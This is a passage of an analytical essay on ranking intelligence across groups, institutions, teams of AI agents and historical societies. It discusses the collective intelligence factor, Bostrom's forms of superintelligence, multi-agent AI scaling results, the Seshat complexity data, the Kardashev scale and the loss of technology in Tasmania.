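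Levin and Resnik reply that experiments should decide how much intelligence to attribute to a system. They consider it justified to describe a group of cells as a problem-solver if doing so helps researchers predict and control it. They cite work in which a 24-hour stimulus led an animal to regrow a leg over the next year and a half, without anyone directing the individual cells. This is a reasonable defence of calling cells problem-solvers, but a weaker defence of any ranking. By their own account, detecting agency depends on the observer's skill and tools, so a system could rise in the ranking because biologists had found a better way to influence it, even if the system itself had not changed.

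## Experiments on groups, and the comparison of institutions with machines

A group of people can take a test together, so researchers can measure how well it solves problems without first deciding whether it is an agent in its own right. If groups that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others, we can rank groups much as psychologists rank people.

### A general factor for groups

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In one study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and planning a shopping trip, then played checkers against a computer. Scores on the five main tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, lower than is usual for individuals, and the first factor accounted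 for 43 per cent of the variance. Among a further 152 groups, it accounted for 44 per cent. Woolley and colleagues called the factor *c*, for collective intelligence, by analogy with *g*.

If the five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would explain about 20 per cent of the variance, or somewhat more in a small sample, so 43 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. A group's *c* score correlated strongly with its scores on pattern puzzles (0.86) and a typing task (0.80), but less strongly with its score on brainstorming (0.38).

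Surprisingly, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' own intelligence. Across both studies, the correlation was 0.15 with their average test score and 0.19 with the best member's score. *c* was more strongly related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and how evenly they shared the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, mainly because the women did better on the test of reading emotions. In the study with 40 groups, *c* correlated at 0.52 with success at checkers, while average intelligence correlated at only 0.18.

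These results don't mean that an organisation can ignore ability when it hires. The researchers formed groups at random, which evens out differences between them. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points among individuals, but only 8.7 for the average of three random people. If team averages varied as much as individual IQs do, a correlation of 0.15 between average IQ and performance would rise to about 0.25, even with the same effect of IQ on performance. Real teams of physicists and of schoolchildren differ even more.

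The experiments also ranked groups only against other groups. Woolley and colleagues had 63 people work alone on one of the tasks, designing a building, but used the results to find out what predicts success, not to compare groups with individuals. A high *c* therefore ranks a group above other groups, just as a high *g* ranks a person above other people, but it doesn't rank the group above a person.

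### Whether the factor is real

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. They also thought low effort might have inflated the correlations between tasks, because some groups seemed to make little effort and a group that isn't trying will do badly at everything. The other possible cause they gave was that the data were nested, meaning that each group's scores came from the same few people, who brought their own abilities to every task. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data didn't support either explanation.

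Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new experiments with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, whereas Woolley and colleagues' correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2 per cent. According to the blog post *Want a smart team?* (2017), which summarises Bates and Gupta's results, the number of women, turn-taking and empathy did not determine how well groups did.

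Part of this difference may come from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta used more tasks that resemble ordinary IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters. People who do well on such tasks individually are likely to do well on them as a group. Their samples were also small, with 26 groups in one study and 40 in each of the others.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that results depended on who had done the research. Of 19 samples, 12 came from Woolley and her collaborators. All of their attempts to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Average IQ correlated with *c* at 0.10 in the collaborators' studies and 0.32 in the independent ones. However, 163 of the 171 correlations between group tasks were positive, so groups that do well at one task tend to do well at others. The dispute is mostly about how strong this tendency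 is and whether it amounts to anything beyond the members' intelligence.

The largest analysis supports Woolley's side. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition. The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't correct for the choice of tests. According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, all 22 studies came from the same team and used its own set of tests, and only about half had been published.

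Two of that team's members have since revised that account. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed a dataset of the same size and found that three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted the data best when arranged in a hierarchy. Most psychologists use a similar hierarchy to describe intelligence in individual people.

Rowe and colleagues describe another review, which found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles. Tasks that involved planning, conflict or creativity needed several factors. This is a more serious problem for ranking institutions, because governments and companies spend much of their time on such tasks. They are also far larger than the groups of at most six people in these experiments.

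### Speed, numbers and quality

A large institution may outperform a person without thinking any better. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system in many general fields.
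- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

Institutions have numbers on their side, which help only if people can divide the work. Suppose a project would take one engineer 10,000 days, and a tenth of it consists of steps that have to follow one another. Those steps take 1,000 days however many engineers there are, so a team of 10,000 would finish about ten times as fast as one engineer. A single mind that thought 10,000 times as fast would finish in a day. (Computer scientists call this limit on dividing work Amdahl's law.)

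Adding more people may not make up for lower quality either. Bostrom doubted that any number of mediocre writers could have produced Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. But he thought each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so the distinction matters most for what a system can do directly.

A 1999 chess game illustrates all three forms. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by plurality vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

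The World Team's enormous advantage in numbers helped because its members could study many lines of play at once. The team clearly played far better than its average member would have, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into any other game. The team had no advantage in speed, since each pair of moves took about two days. It couldn't match the quality of Kasparov's judgement, because thousands of people who each misjudge a position don't necessarily judge it correctly together.

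The rules mattered too. Four young experts recommended moves, and for much of the game voters followed one of them, Irina Krush, but a beginner's vote still counted as much as a master's. If Kasparov had joined the World Team, he would have had one vote among thousands, and the team might have played hardly any better. The game shows that a crowd can outplay nearly all of its members and still lose to one person, though a single game can't show how the team would have done under other rules.

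### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

Some writers think corporations are already superintelligences. The novelist Charles Stross called them "slow AI" in a 2017 talk, because they pursue goals such as profit that may conflict with what people want. The technologist Ramez Naam had used the comparison in 2014 to argue against an intelligence explosion. A chip company like Intel uses the combined minds of thousands of engineers and a great deal of computing power to design better computers. If this counts as superhuman intelligence improving itself, it has gone on for decades without an explosion.

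The blogger Scott Alexander replied to such claims in 2015 that organising many minds doesn't produce a better kind of mind. He argued that no number of chimpanzees could form a team that learned to write, and no number of ordinary eight-year-olds could beat a chess grandmaster. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, argued that a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have found its best player, but probably couldn't have played far above that player's level. Boeing, by contrast, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. Arbital added that an outsider can often see a better way for a corporation to reach its goals, which wouldn't be true of a superintelligence.

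Arbital's examples fit the idea of dominance. Boeing designs airliners better than any individual but would have lost to the world champion at Go, so neither dominates the other. Alexander's examples are less conclusive, because they assume that the team has to play the game itself. Two years before Kasparov beat the World Team, he lost a match to Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. No team at IBM could have beaten him by discussing moves, so IBM counts as better than Kasparov at chess only if we let it build a machine first.

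People who call corporations superintelligent are right that some existing systems greatly exceed any individual at important tasks and can be hard to control. But Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires a system to vastly outperform every current cognitive system, including corporations, so no current corporation could qualify, however capable it was.

Naam's argument also depends on the assumption that a machine would have to improve the way a company does. A company that wants another engineer as good as its best one has to find or train that person. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can be copied exactly, including everything it has learned, and that the copies can share their experience quickly. Intel's history is therefore weak evidence of how fast such a system would improve, unless adding copies helps as little as adding staff.

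### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can test this directly by running the same AI model alone and as a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The agents were language models that could use tools and act over many steps. In independent teams, the agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another. In centralised teams, an orchestrator agent assigned work to the others and reviewed it. Hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and some debate.

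The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, and how much higher or lower the success rates were for the worst and best kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% (independent) | +81% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% (independent) | +9% (decentralised) |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% (independent) | +6% (decentralised) |
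| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% (centralised) | +2% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% (independent) | −2% (hybrid) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% (independent) | −39% (hybrid) |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but this average combines very large gains and losses. Financial analysis suited teams because it divides naturally. One agent could read the news and regulations, another could search company filings, and a third could assess operations, while the orchestrator combined what they found. The planning tasks involved making objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves: look up the recipe, place the stones and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, although this information was immediately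 available. The agents spent much of their budget on messages.

Among teams, more organisation was usually better than less. Independent teams did worst on five of the six kinds of task, presumably because their mistakes went uncaught. But the best structure depended on the task, and the most elaborate one, the hybrid, came first only on the two kinds of task where every team did worse than a single agent. Hybrid teams also needed about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to match a single agent's performance.

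Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because decentralised teams still helped with office work, where the single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and most teams didn't help much with command-line work, where it succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. Measuring gains in relative terms also favours difficult tasks. An agent that already succeeds more than 55 per cent of the time cannot improve by 81 per cent, because its score would exceed 100 per cent. Their full statistical model explained only 37 per cent of the variance in performance on new combinations, though it correctly predicted the best structure for 87 per cent of them.

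Unlike most real institutions, the teams in the experiment had to share a total budget of steps equal to the single agent's, so the experiment tested whether to divide a fixed amount of thinking among several agents. A company that hires people increases the amount of thinking it can do. Adding agents with their own budgets might help where dividing one budget didn't. The teams were also small, with at most four agents, and the models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old.

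Communication becomes more of a burden as teams grow. If every agent talks to every other, four agents have 6 channels and eight have 28. The 50,000 members of the World Team would have had about 1.25 billion. An orchestrator reduces the number of channels to one per agent but has to handle all of them itself. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares this trade-off with economies and diseconomies of scale in firms, which save money by growing until the cost of coordination exceeds the savings.

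*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found such a turning point in teams of agents that built web applications. (The title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.) The number of tokens each agent used fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. This doesn't show which team size does the best work, and a company might pay for an inefficient team that solved a problem no smaller one could.

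### Ten thousand experts with the tools of 2010

Genewein and colleagues set their threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with an institution. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The experts would therefore put at least 100,000 person-years into each problem, and the machine would have to do better in about a year. It would have to do this for virtually all tasks that people care about, so a machine that could only prove theorems wouldn't qualify.

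Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 because better tools and education make people more capable, so the human level would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task. IBM did something similar on a small scale when it built Deep Blue. They think experts limited to the technology of 2010 would not have time to build an ASI.

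The bar also avoids the World Team's difficulty with voting, because the experts can organise themselves in whatever way works best, and can leave a task to their best individual if a group would get in the way. A group therefore can never do worse than its best member. The AI index described earlier was built on the same assumption about committees of experts, without an argument for it. The results from teams of agents show that this is a strong assumption for real groups, which often don't know in advance which structure will suit a task.

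No such group of experts has ever existed, so nobody can run the comparison. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described how an OpenAI system had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. The hypothesis was that a standard kind of logic problem takes exponentially long to solve, and specialists had failed to settle it for more than two decades. But tens of thousands of them never worked on it together, and we can only guess what that many could have done in ten years.

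Even if someone could run it, the comparison would not measure intelligence alone. The human side's results would also depend on the experts' number, organisation and tools, and on the time they had. The bar fixes all of these, along with the experts' abilities, but limits only the machine's time. An ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it could use any amount of electricity. Passing the bar would show that the machine can achieve more, which is what matters for most practical purposes. It wouldn't show that any one copy thinks better than an expert, so the machine might be only a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

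Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system counts as an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference. Its advantage is that both sides use the same tools, so the human baseline can't move. They rejected it partly because it could set the bar much higher, and partly because it might suggest that people had become obsolete, although the system would still need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. It also measures something different, since a system could pass either because people had nothing to add or because it was bad at using their help. The Minecraft teams show that extra members can make a capable agent perform worse.

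The date chosen for the experts' tools greatly affects how hard the standard is for a machine to meet. Experts today can use AI systems to write software, search the literature and check proofs, all of which these systems do much better than those of 2010. A machine could therefore outperform tens of thousands of experts with the tools of 2010 but lose to the same experts with the tools of 2026.

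## Historical evidence on ranking societies and technologies

Experts in 2026 can solve problems that experts in 2010 could not, though their brains are no different. Tools and organisation differ much more between a band of foragers and a modern state, and scholars have long used them to rank societies. Many assumed that a society with better tools and more government must also have more intelligent members.

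### Savagery, barbarism and civilisation

The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan, in *Ancient Society* (1877), divided human history into seven stages: three of savagery, three of barbarism and one of civilisation. Each stage after the first began with an advance in technology: in order, fishing and fire, the bow and arrow, pottery, domestic animals, iron smelting, and a phonetic alphabet. Morgan believed that all peoples passed through the stages in this order, and that living tribes therefore showed what the ancestors of Europeans had been like.

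Lewis Henry Morgan adjusted his tests for ranking societies when they gave awkward results. Few American animals were worth domesticating, so in the Americas he accepted irrigated maize and adobe brick in place of domestic animals. The ancient Britons had iron, but he placed them a stage below iron-smelting societies because more advanced neighbours had influenced them. He admitted that his line between savagery and barbarism was "necessarily arbitrary".

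The English philosopher Herbert Spencer ranked societies by how many layers of groups they contained. In *The Principles of Sociology*, a simple society is a single group, a compound one unites several groups under a supreme chief, and a doubly compound one unites several compound societies. He classed Great Britain and the Roman Empire as trebly compound. Like Morgan, Spencer held that societies had to pass through the grades in order, but the two often disagreed about which society was higher.

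| Society | Morgan's stage (1 to 7) | Spencer's grade (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Tahitians | 2 (middle savagery) | 3 (doubly compound) |
| Iroquois | 4 (lower barbarism) | 3 (doubly compound) |
| Aztecs | 5 (middle barbarism) | 4 (trebly compound) |
| Greeks of Homer's time | 6 (upper barbarism) | 2 (compound) |

Morgan ranked Homer's Greeks first of these four, and Spencer ranked them last. Morgan mostly ranked technology, which is part of capability, while Spencer ranked levels of organisation. Each treated his ranking as the order of social evolution.

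Morgan was inconsistent about whether his stages also ranked minds. In his first chapter, he explained the similar histories of different peoples by saying that all races have the same brain. Two chapters later, he wrote that the brain had gradually grown as inventions accumulated, and that Native Americans had "inferior mental endowments". His contemporary Edward Tylor also used three stages and, in a passage that the Pitt Rivers Museum reproduces, said that civilised life began with writing. Yet according to BRANCH, a reference site on nineteenth-century Britain, Tylor thought that one mind united all of humanity. He could therefore rank societies without ranking the brains of their members.

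Franz Boas attacked the reasoning behind such schemes in *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology* (1896). He argued that the same custom can arise in different ways, so finding it in two places doesn't show that both peoples had the same history. Navajo clans, for example, formed when separate groups joined together, while clans on the North Pacific coast formed when growing tribes split. Some peoples wear masks to hide from the spirits of disease, and others to remember the dead.

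This is a strong objection to treating living tribes as a record of Europe's past. It is a weaker objection to ranking societies as they are, because a people either smelts iron or doesn't, however it learned to. But Boas also insisted that researchers prove things are comparable before comparing them. Psychologists later required something similar of intelligence tests, which they called measurement invariance.

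### One component for ten thousand years of history

Researchers can now test whether the features of complex societies occur together. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological information. They chose 30 places, three in each of ten world regions, and recorded who controlled each place at the turn of every century. The earliest records date from 9600 BC and the latest from AD 1900. They studied 414 polities, which are independent political groups ranging from villages to empires.

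They combined 51 variables into nine measures. Three measure size, using the polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest town. The other six cover hierarchical levels, specialised government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, kinds of literature, and money.

Turchin and colleagues found that all nine measures correlated with one another, at between 0.49 and 0.88. They had expected to need two dimensions, one for scale and one for everything else, but the first principal component accounted for 77.2 per cent of the variance. By the formula given earlier for test scores, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.74. The share is larger than is usual for people's scores on mental tests, so a single scale fits societies better than it fits people.

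The researchers also checked whether the pattern held across continents. They fitted a statistical model to all the regions but one, then used it to predict each measure in the remaining region from the other eight measures. A score of 1 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America, 0.70 for East Asia and 0.53 for Europe, but 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where there were only eight cases to predict. Population was the easiest measure to predict, and government and money were the hardest.

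These results are good evidence that large polities tend to develop similar institutions even without contact with each other. Turchin and colleagues interpret the component as what enables many people to act together politically. They say that more complex societies are not necessarily better.

However, some of the agreement comes from the choice of measures. Three of the nine measure size in different ways, and the researchers chose all nine as signs of complexity. The data's long span, from the first farmers to the nineteenth century, also raises the correlations, just as a wide range of release dates does for AI models.

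### Size, then writing, then size again

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, reanalysed the same data and found a pattern that the single component does not show. They first corrected the count, noting that the data cover 285 polities at 414 points in time. Some polities therefore appear more than once, such as medieval Iceland's Commonwealth, which appears three times.

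Shin and colleagues then looked at the second component, which accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance. A society scores high on it if its writing, texts and money are advanced for its overall complexity, and low if its population and territory are large for that complexity. As overall complexity rose, the average score fell, then rose, then fell again. It would have stayed flat if societies grew evenly in every respect.

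"Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution" infers that societies first grow mainly in size. At a point called the scale threshold, further growth seems to depend on better ways of keeping records and exchanging goods, so these start to develop faster. Upper Egypt was near this point in about 3600 BC, and Iceland in about AD 1000. Past a second point, the information threshold, societies again grow faster in size. Susiana, in what is now Iran, was near the information threshold in about 3000 BC.

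The interpretation is plausible, since a ruler can't tax a million people without keeping records. But the phases are averages, and societies varied most in the middle phase. Few American societies in the sample reached even the scale threshold, and the sample leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs. Shin and colleagues suggest that the Americas' lack of large pack and riding animals limited the size of states, and that smaller states had less need for writing.

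The Inca empire was the only American case that passed both thresholds. In 1500 it scored 0.02 on the main component, close to the 0.20 of Japan's Kansai region in 500. But the Inca had a vast territory and population alongside a very low score on the second component, −2.26, because they kept records on knotted cords and had no coins. They would rank lower if writing counted for more, and higher if territory did.

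The 77 per cent figure also has a more technical problem. In their *Supplementary Information*, Shin and colleagues show that the scores form two clusters, one of mostly small, early societies and one of mostly large, later ones. Suppose that half of all societies are villages and half are states, and that within each half the nine measures are unrelated. If the average state is 3.4 standard deviations above the average village on every measure, the first component will still account for 77 per cent of the variance. We could then rank states above villages, but ranking one village above another would mean very little.

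Shin and colleagues think the lower cluster is probably an artefact of where the records for each place begin, though they couldn't rule out that societies really settle in the upper one. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, analysed 271 past societies and also found two broad types, which they divided into five smaller clusters. They also used a version of Seshat, as do six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity in the recent review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, so an error in the database could affect most of the field.

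### Missing data and the gods

Turchin and colleagues had no value for about 3,700 of their 21,000 entries, or 18 per cent. Leaving out every record with a gap would have removed nearly half the data, mostly on small, early or little-studied societies. Instead, they made many copies of the dataset and filled the gaps in each with different plausible values. The first component's share of the variance barely changed between copies. Shin and colleagues examined 20 of the copies and concluded that uncertainty about the missing values doesn't explain the main result.

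A later Seshat paper, by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2019), handled missing data much less well. It reported that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become very large. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 490 of the 801 entries on such gods, or 61 per cent, were unknown, and that the 2019 analysis had treated them all as known absences. Most of the unknown entries concerned smaller societies, which often left no written evidence. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known entries, belief in such gods appeared before the rise in social complexity.

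The team retracted the paper in 2021, as Retraction Watch reported. It later published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, which reports that the main findings do not change significantly. In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* (2020), a group of historians and archaeologists had raised wider concerns about how Seshat codes its sources. The Seshat team replied in *A new era in the study of global history is born* that these criticisms rested on misunderstandings of its methods.

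The mistake about missing gods does not affect the single component, because Turchin and colleagues did not treat missing data as evidence of absence. Beheim and colleagues make another criticism that is more relevant to ranking. When an empire conquers a region, Seshat gives the region the empire's characteristics. The population figures for the Deccan in India, Sogdiana in Central Asia and the Kachi Plain in Pakistan therefore jump from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century. These figures are correct for the polity in control, but they show little about how the local people had changed.

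### Graeber and Wengrow's case against stages

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that societies have never followed a standard path from small equal bands to large unequal states. One of their examples is the Cheyenne and Lakota of the Great Plains, who appointed police for the summer bison hunt and let them whip offenders and destroy their property. When the hunting season ended, people dispersed into small groups and nobody had such powers. A scheme like Spencer's would have to place the same people at a higher stage during the hunting season than during the rest of the year.

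Other societies had some of the features that stage theories group together, but not all of them. At Poverty Point in Louisiana, people who did not farm built enormous earthworks about 3,600 years ago. In what is now Ukraine, settlements of thousands of people arose from about 4100 BC without palaces or other clear signs of a ruling class. Graeber and Wengrow also divide power into control of violence, control of information and personal charisma. Modern states combine all three, but many earlier societies had only one or two, so a society can have more of one without having the others.

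The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah replied in the *New York Review of Books* that the book often moves from a lack of evidence of rulers to confidence that there were none. The Ukrainian settlements are an example, since some archaeologists think people lived in them only part of the year. The historian Walter Scheidel accepted that early societies were diverse but objected that the book doesn't explain why hierarchical farming states eventually took over most of the world.

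These examples refute the claim that every society must pass through the same stages. They are weaker evidence against Turchin and colleagues, who found a strong tendency rather than a law. A component that accounts for 77 per cent of the variance leaves room for many exceptions. Other work on long-term change supports a middle position. *Evolving the Anthropocene* describes the history of societies as a branching tree with reversals and extinctions, and *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that losses of complexity occur but gains are more common.

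Graeber and Wengrow's evidence does show a limit of the Seshat data, though. Seshat has only one data point per century, so it can't show that a people changes its form of government twice a year. Its measures also favour the ways states organise people. A city run by neighbourhood assemblies would score low for levels of hierarchy and specialised officials, however well it solved its problems. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that critics want more attention to horizontal forms of organisation, and propose to study them.

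### What size and administration say about intelligence

If intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals by using information, a large state with archives and a civil service is in some respects more intelligent than a village. It can plan a canal hundreds of kilometres long, keep track of who owes tax and learn from records of past floods. The state as a whole, rather than any one official, performs these tasks well.

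But the scale mostly records what a society has, not how well it does. Two states may have the same number of ministries while only one can prevent a famine. The scale also leaves out some kinds of complexity. Turchin and colleagues mention the Aranda of Australia, whose kinship system has many complicated rules about who may marry whom. Those rules add nothing to a score based on territory, officials and coins.

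Complex societies also don't do better at everything. In 1845 the British navy sent Sir John Franklin to the Canadian Arctic with two ships, steam engines and several years' supply of food. The ships became trapped in ice near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. Spencer put Great Britain in his highest grade and most Inuit in his lowest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sailors, since the area might not have fed so many extra people at once. Even so, Inuit knew how to make clothes, shelter and hunting gear from local materials, knowledge that one of the world's most powerful states lacked.

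The scale is even less informative about individuals. When an empire conquered the Deccan, the region's score rose sharply, but the conquest did not make anyone living there more intelligent. A French peasant under Louis XIV belonged to a far more complex polity than a Cheyenne hunter did, but may never have had to read, navigate or speak in a council.

### The Kardashev scale

The best-known ranking of technological civilisations is based on how much power they use, not on their institutions. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to estimate what radio signals we might receive from other civilisations. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as humanity did in 1964, roughly 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of its galaxy.

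In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan filled in the gaps with a formula,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, so K = (13.3 − 6) / 10 = 0.73. Each increase of 0.1 represents ten times as much power. Sagan also moved Type I up to 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times humanity's present use, so people who call us a Type 0.7 civilisation are using his version of the scale. By Kardashev's original definition, we have already reached Type I.

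| User of power | Watts | K |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people living on food alone | 10⁶ | 0 |
| Humanity today | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| All the world's photosynthesis | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.81 |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |

Power is measured on a ratio scale, but K is not, because it is logarithmic. A civilisation at 0.8 uses ten thousand times as much power as one at 0.4, not twice as much, and K = 0 is set by convention at a million watts. Equal steps in K still represent equal ratios of power, whereas equal steps on most scales of intelligence have no such fixed meaning.

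Power is a poor measure of what a civilisation can do. By this measure, the world's plants and algae rank above humanity. An electric kettle uses about a hundred times as much power as a human brain. Using power more efficiently even lowers a civilisation's K. A city that replaces its old light bulbs with LEDs, for example, gets the same light for about a sixth of the power. Sagan partly recognised the problem and added a letter for how much information a civilisation holds, which made his ranking two-dimensional. The cosmologist John Barrow later proposed ranking civilisations by how small a thing they can manipulate, from buildings down to genes, atoms and still smaller things. A society might advance a long way on Barrow's scale without using any more power.

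An advanced civilisation might also have good reasons not to climb Kardashev's scale. If humanity generated 10¹⁶ watts from nuclear fuel on Earth, the waste heat would be about 20 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, compared with the roughly 4 watts per square metre trapped by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2024 the astronomers Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam calculated that if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, waste heat could make a planet like ours uninhabitable within about a thousand years. A civilisation could avoid this by collecting more energy in space or by choosing to stop increasing its energy use.

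Kardashev's defenders reply that the scale does what he designed it for. Astronomers know nothing about alien minds or governments, but they can look for alien waste heat. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for it and found none in which a civilisation was obviously using most of the starlight. Milan Ćirković argued the same year that the scale should be refined rather than replaced. Energy also limits many projects, since even a very intelligent civilisation needs it to lift a mountain. *Evolving the Anthropocene* notes that in human history, energy use per person has tended to rise with the size and complexity of societies. The scale is therefore reasonable for ranking how much physical work civilisations can do and for deciding what to look for in the sky, but it gives no reason to think that a civilisation at 0.8 is more intelligent than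 one at 0.7.

### How the same brains lose a technology

Tasmania is the most famous test of whether simple tools imply simple minds. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there with one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. They had no bone tools or fitted clothing, though earlier islanders probably had both. Spencer listed the Tasmanians among his simple societies.

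In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation that doesn't involve intelligence. Suppose that in each generation everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people, through luck or insight, do better. In a large population, somebody will probably match or beat the old master and become the next generation's model. In a small one, perhaps nobody will, and the skill declines. Henrich's formula for the change in average skill in a generation is

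Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of people learning from one another, α is how much the typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Skill grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577).

The critical number is about 620 people for a technique with an α/β of 7, and about 4,600 for a harder one with an α/β of 9. A population of 4,000 could therefore improve the easier technique indefinitely while losing the harder one, even if its members were as clever as the people across the water.

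The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that Henrich's model doesn't describe how people really learn, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their needs. He argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend on their environment and how often they move, not on the size of their population. People make elaborate equipment where a failed hunt means starvation, and less equipment where they have to carry everything. Mark Collard and colleagues had also found that environmental risk predicted hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population did. Henrich replied that Read had misunderstood the model.

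Evidence from the Pacific fits Henrich better. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. There were exceptions, such as Yap, which had more than twice as many kinds as the Trobriand Islands despite its smaller population. Ten societies are too few to settle the matter, but the islands' similar environments make Read's explanation less convincing there.

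Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested experimentally whether larger groups are better at preserving and improving technologies. They showed players of a computer game how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, then let them play in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and learn from one another. In larger groups, skills deteriorated less, players improved them more often, and both techniques were more likely to survive. The researchers assigned players to group sizes at random, so differences in intelligence don't explain the result. A game with 16 players can't show whether size still matters in populations of thousands, or whether it explains what happened in Tasmania.

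Neither Henrich's explanation nor Read's requires the Tasmanians to have had worse brains. Henrich argues that they had too few people to learn from, and Read that they didn't need more tools. Shin and colleagues raise the possibility that small societies in general may not have enough interacting minds to invent and maintain complex technologies.

A person can live among complex technologies without being able to make them. In 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. He smelted iron ore in a microwave oven and spent over £1,000 and several months, but the toaster lasted only about five seconds when he plugged it in.

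## How ladder metaphors affect reasoning about superintelligence

Most people encounter the scale of intelligence as a picture or comparison long before they see any test scores. A few of these images recur in debates about AI. Each author used an image to make a particular point, but readers often infer more than the author argued, because a ladder reintroduces the assumptions of the great chain of being.

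### Mice, ants and schoolchildren

In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom said that people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and the physicist Ed Witten at the other. His own line starts with a mouse, continues to a chimpanzee and reaches the village idiot much further along, with Witten just beyond. He expected AI to take many years over each early step but only "a few moments" to get from the village idiot to Witten.

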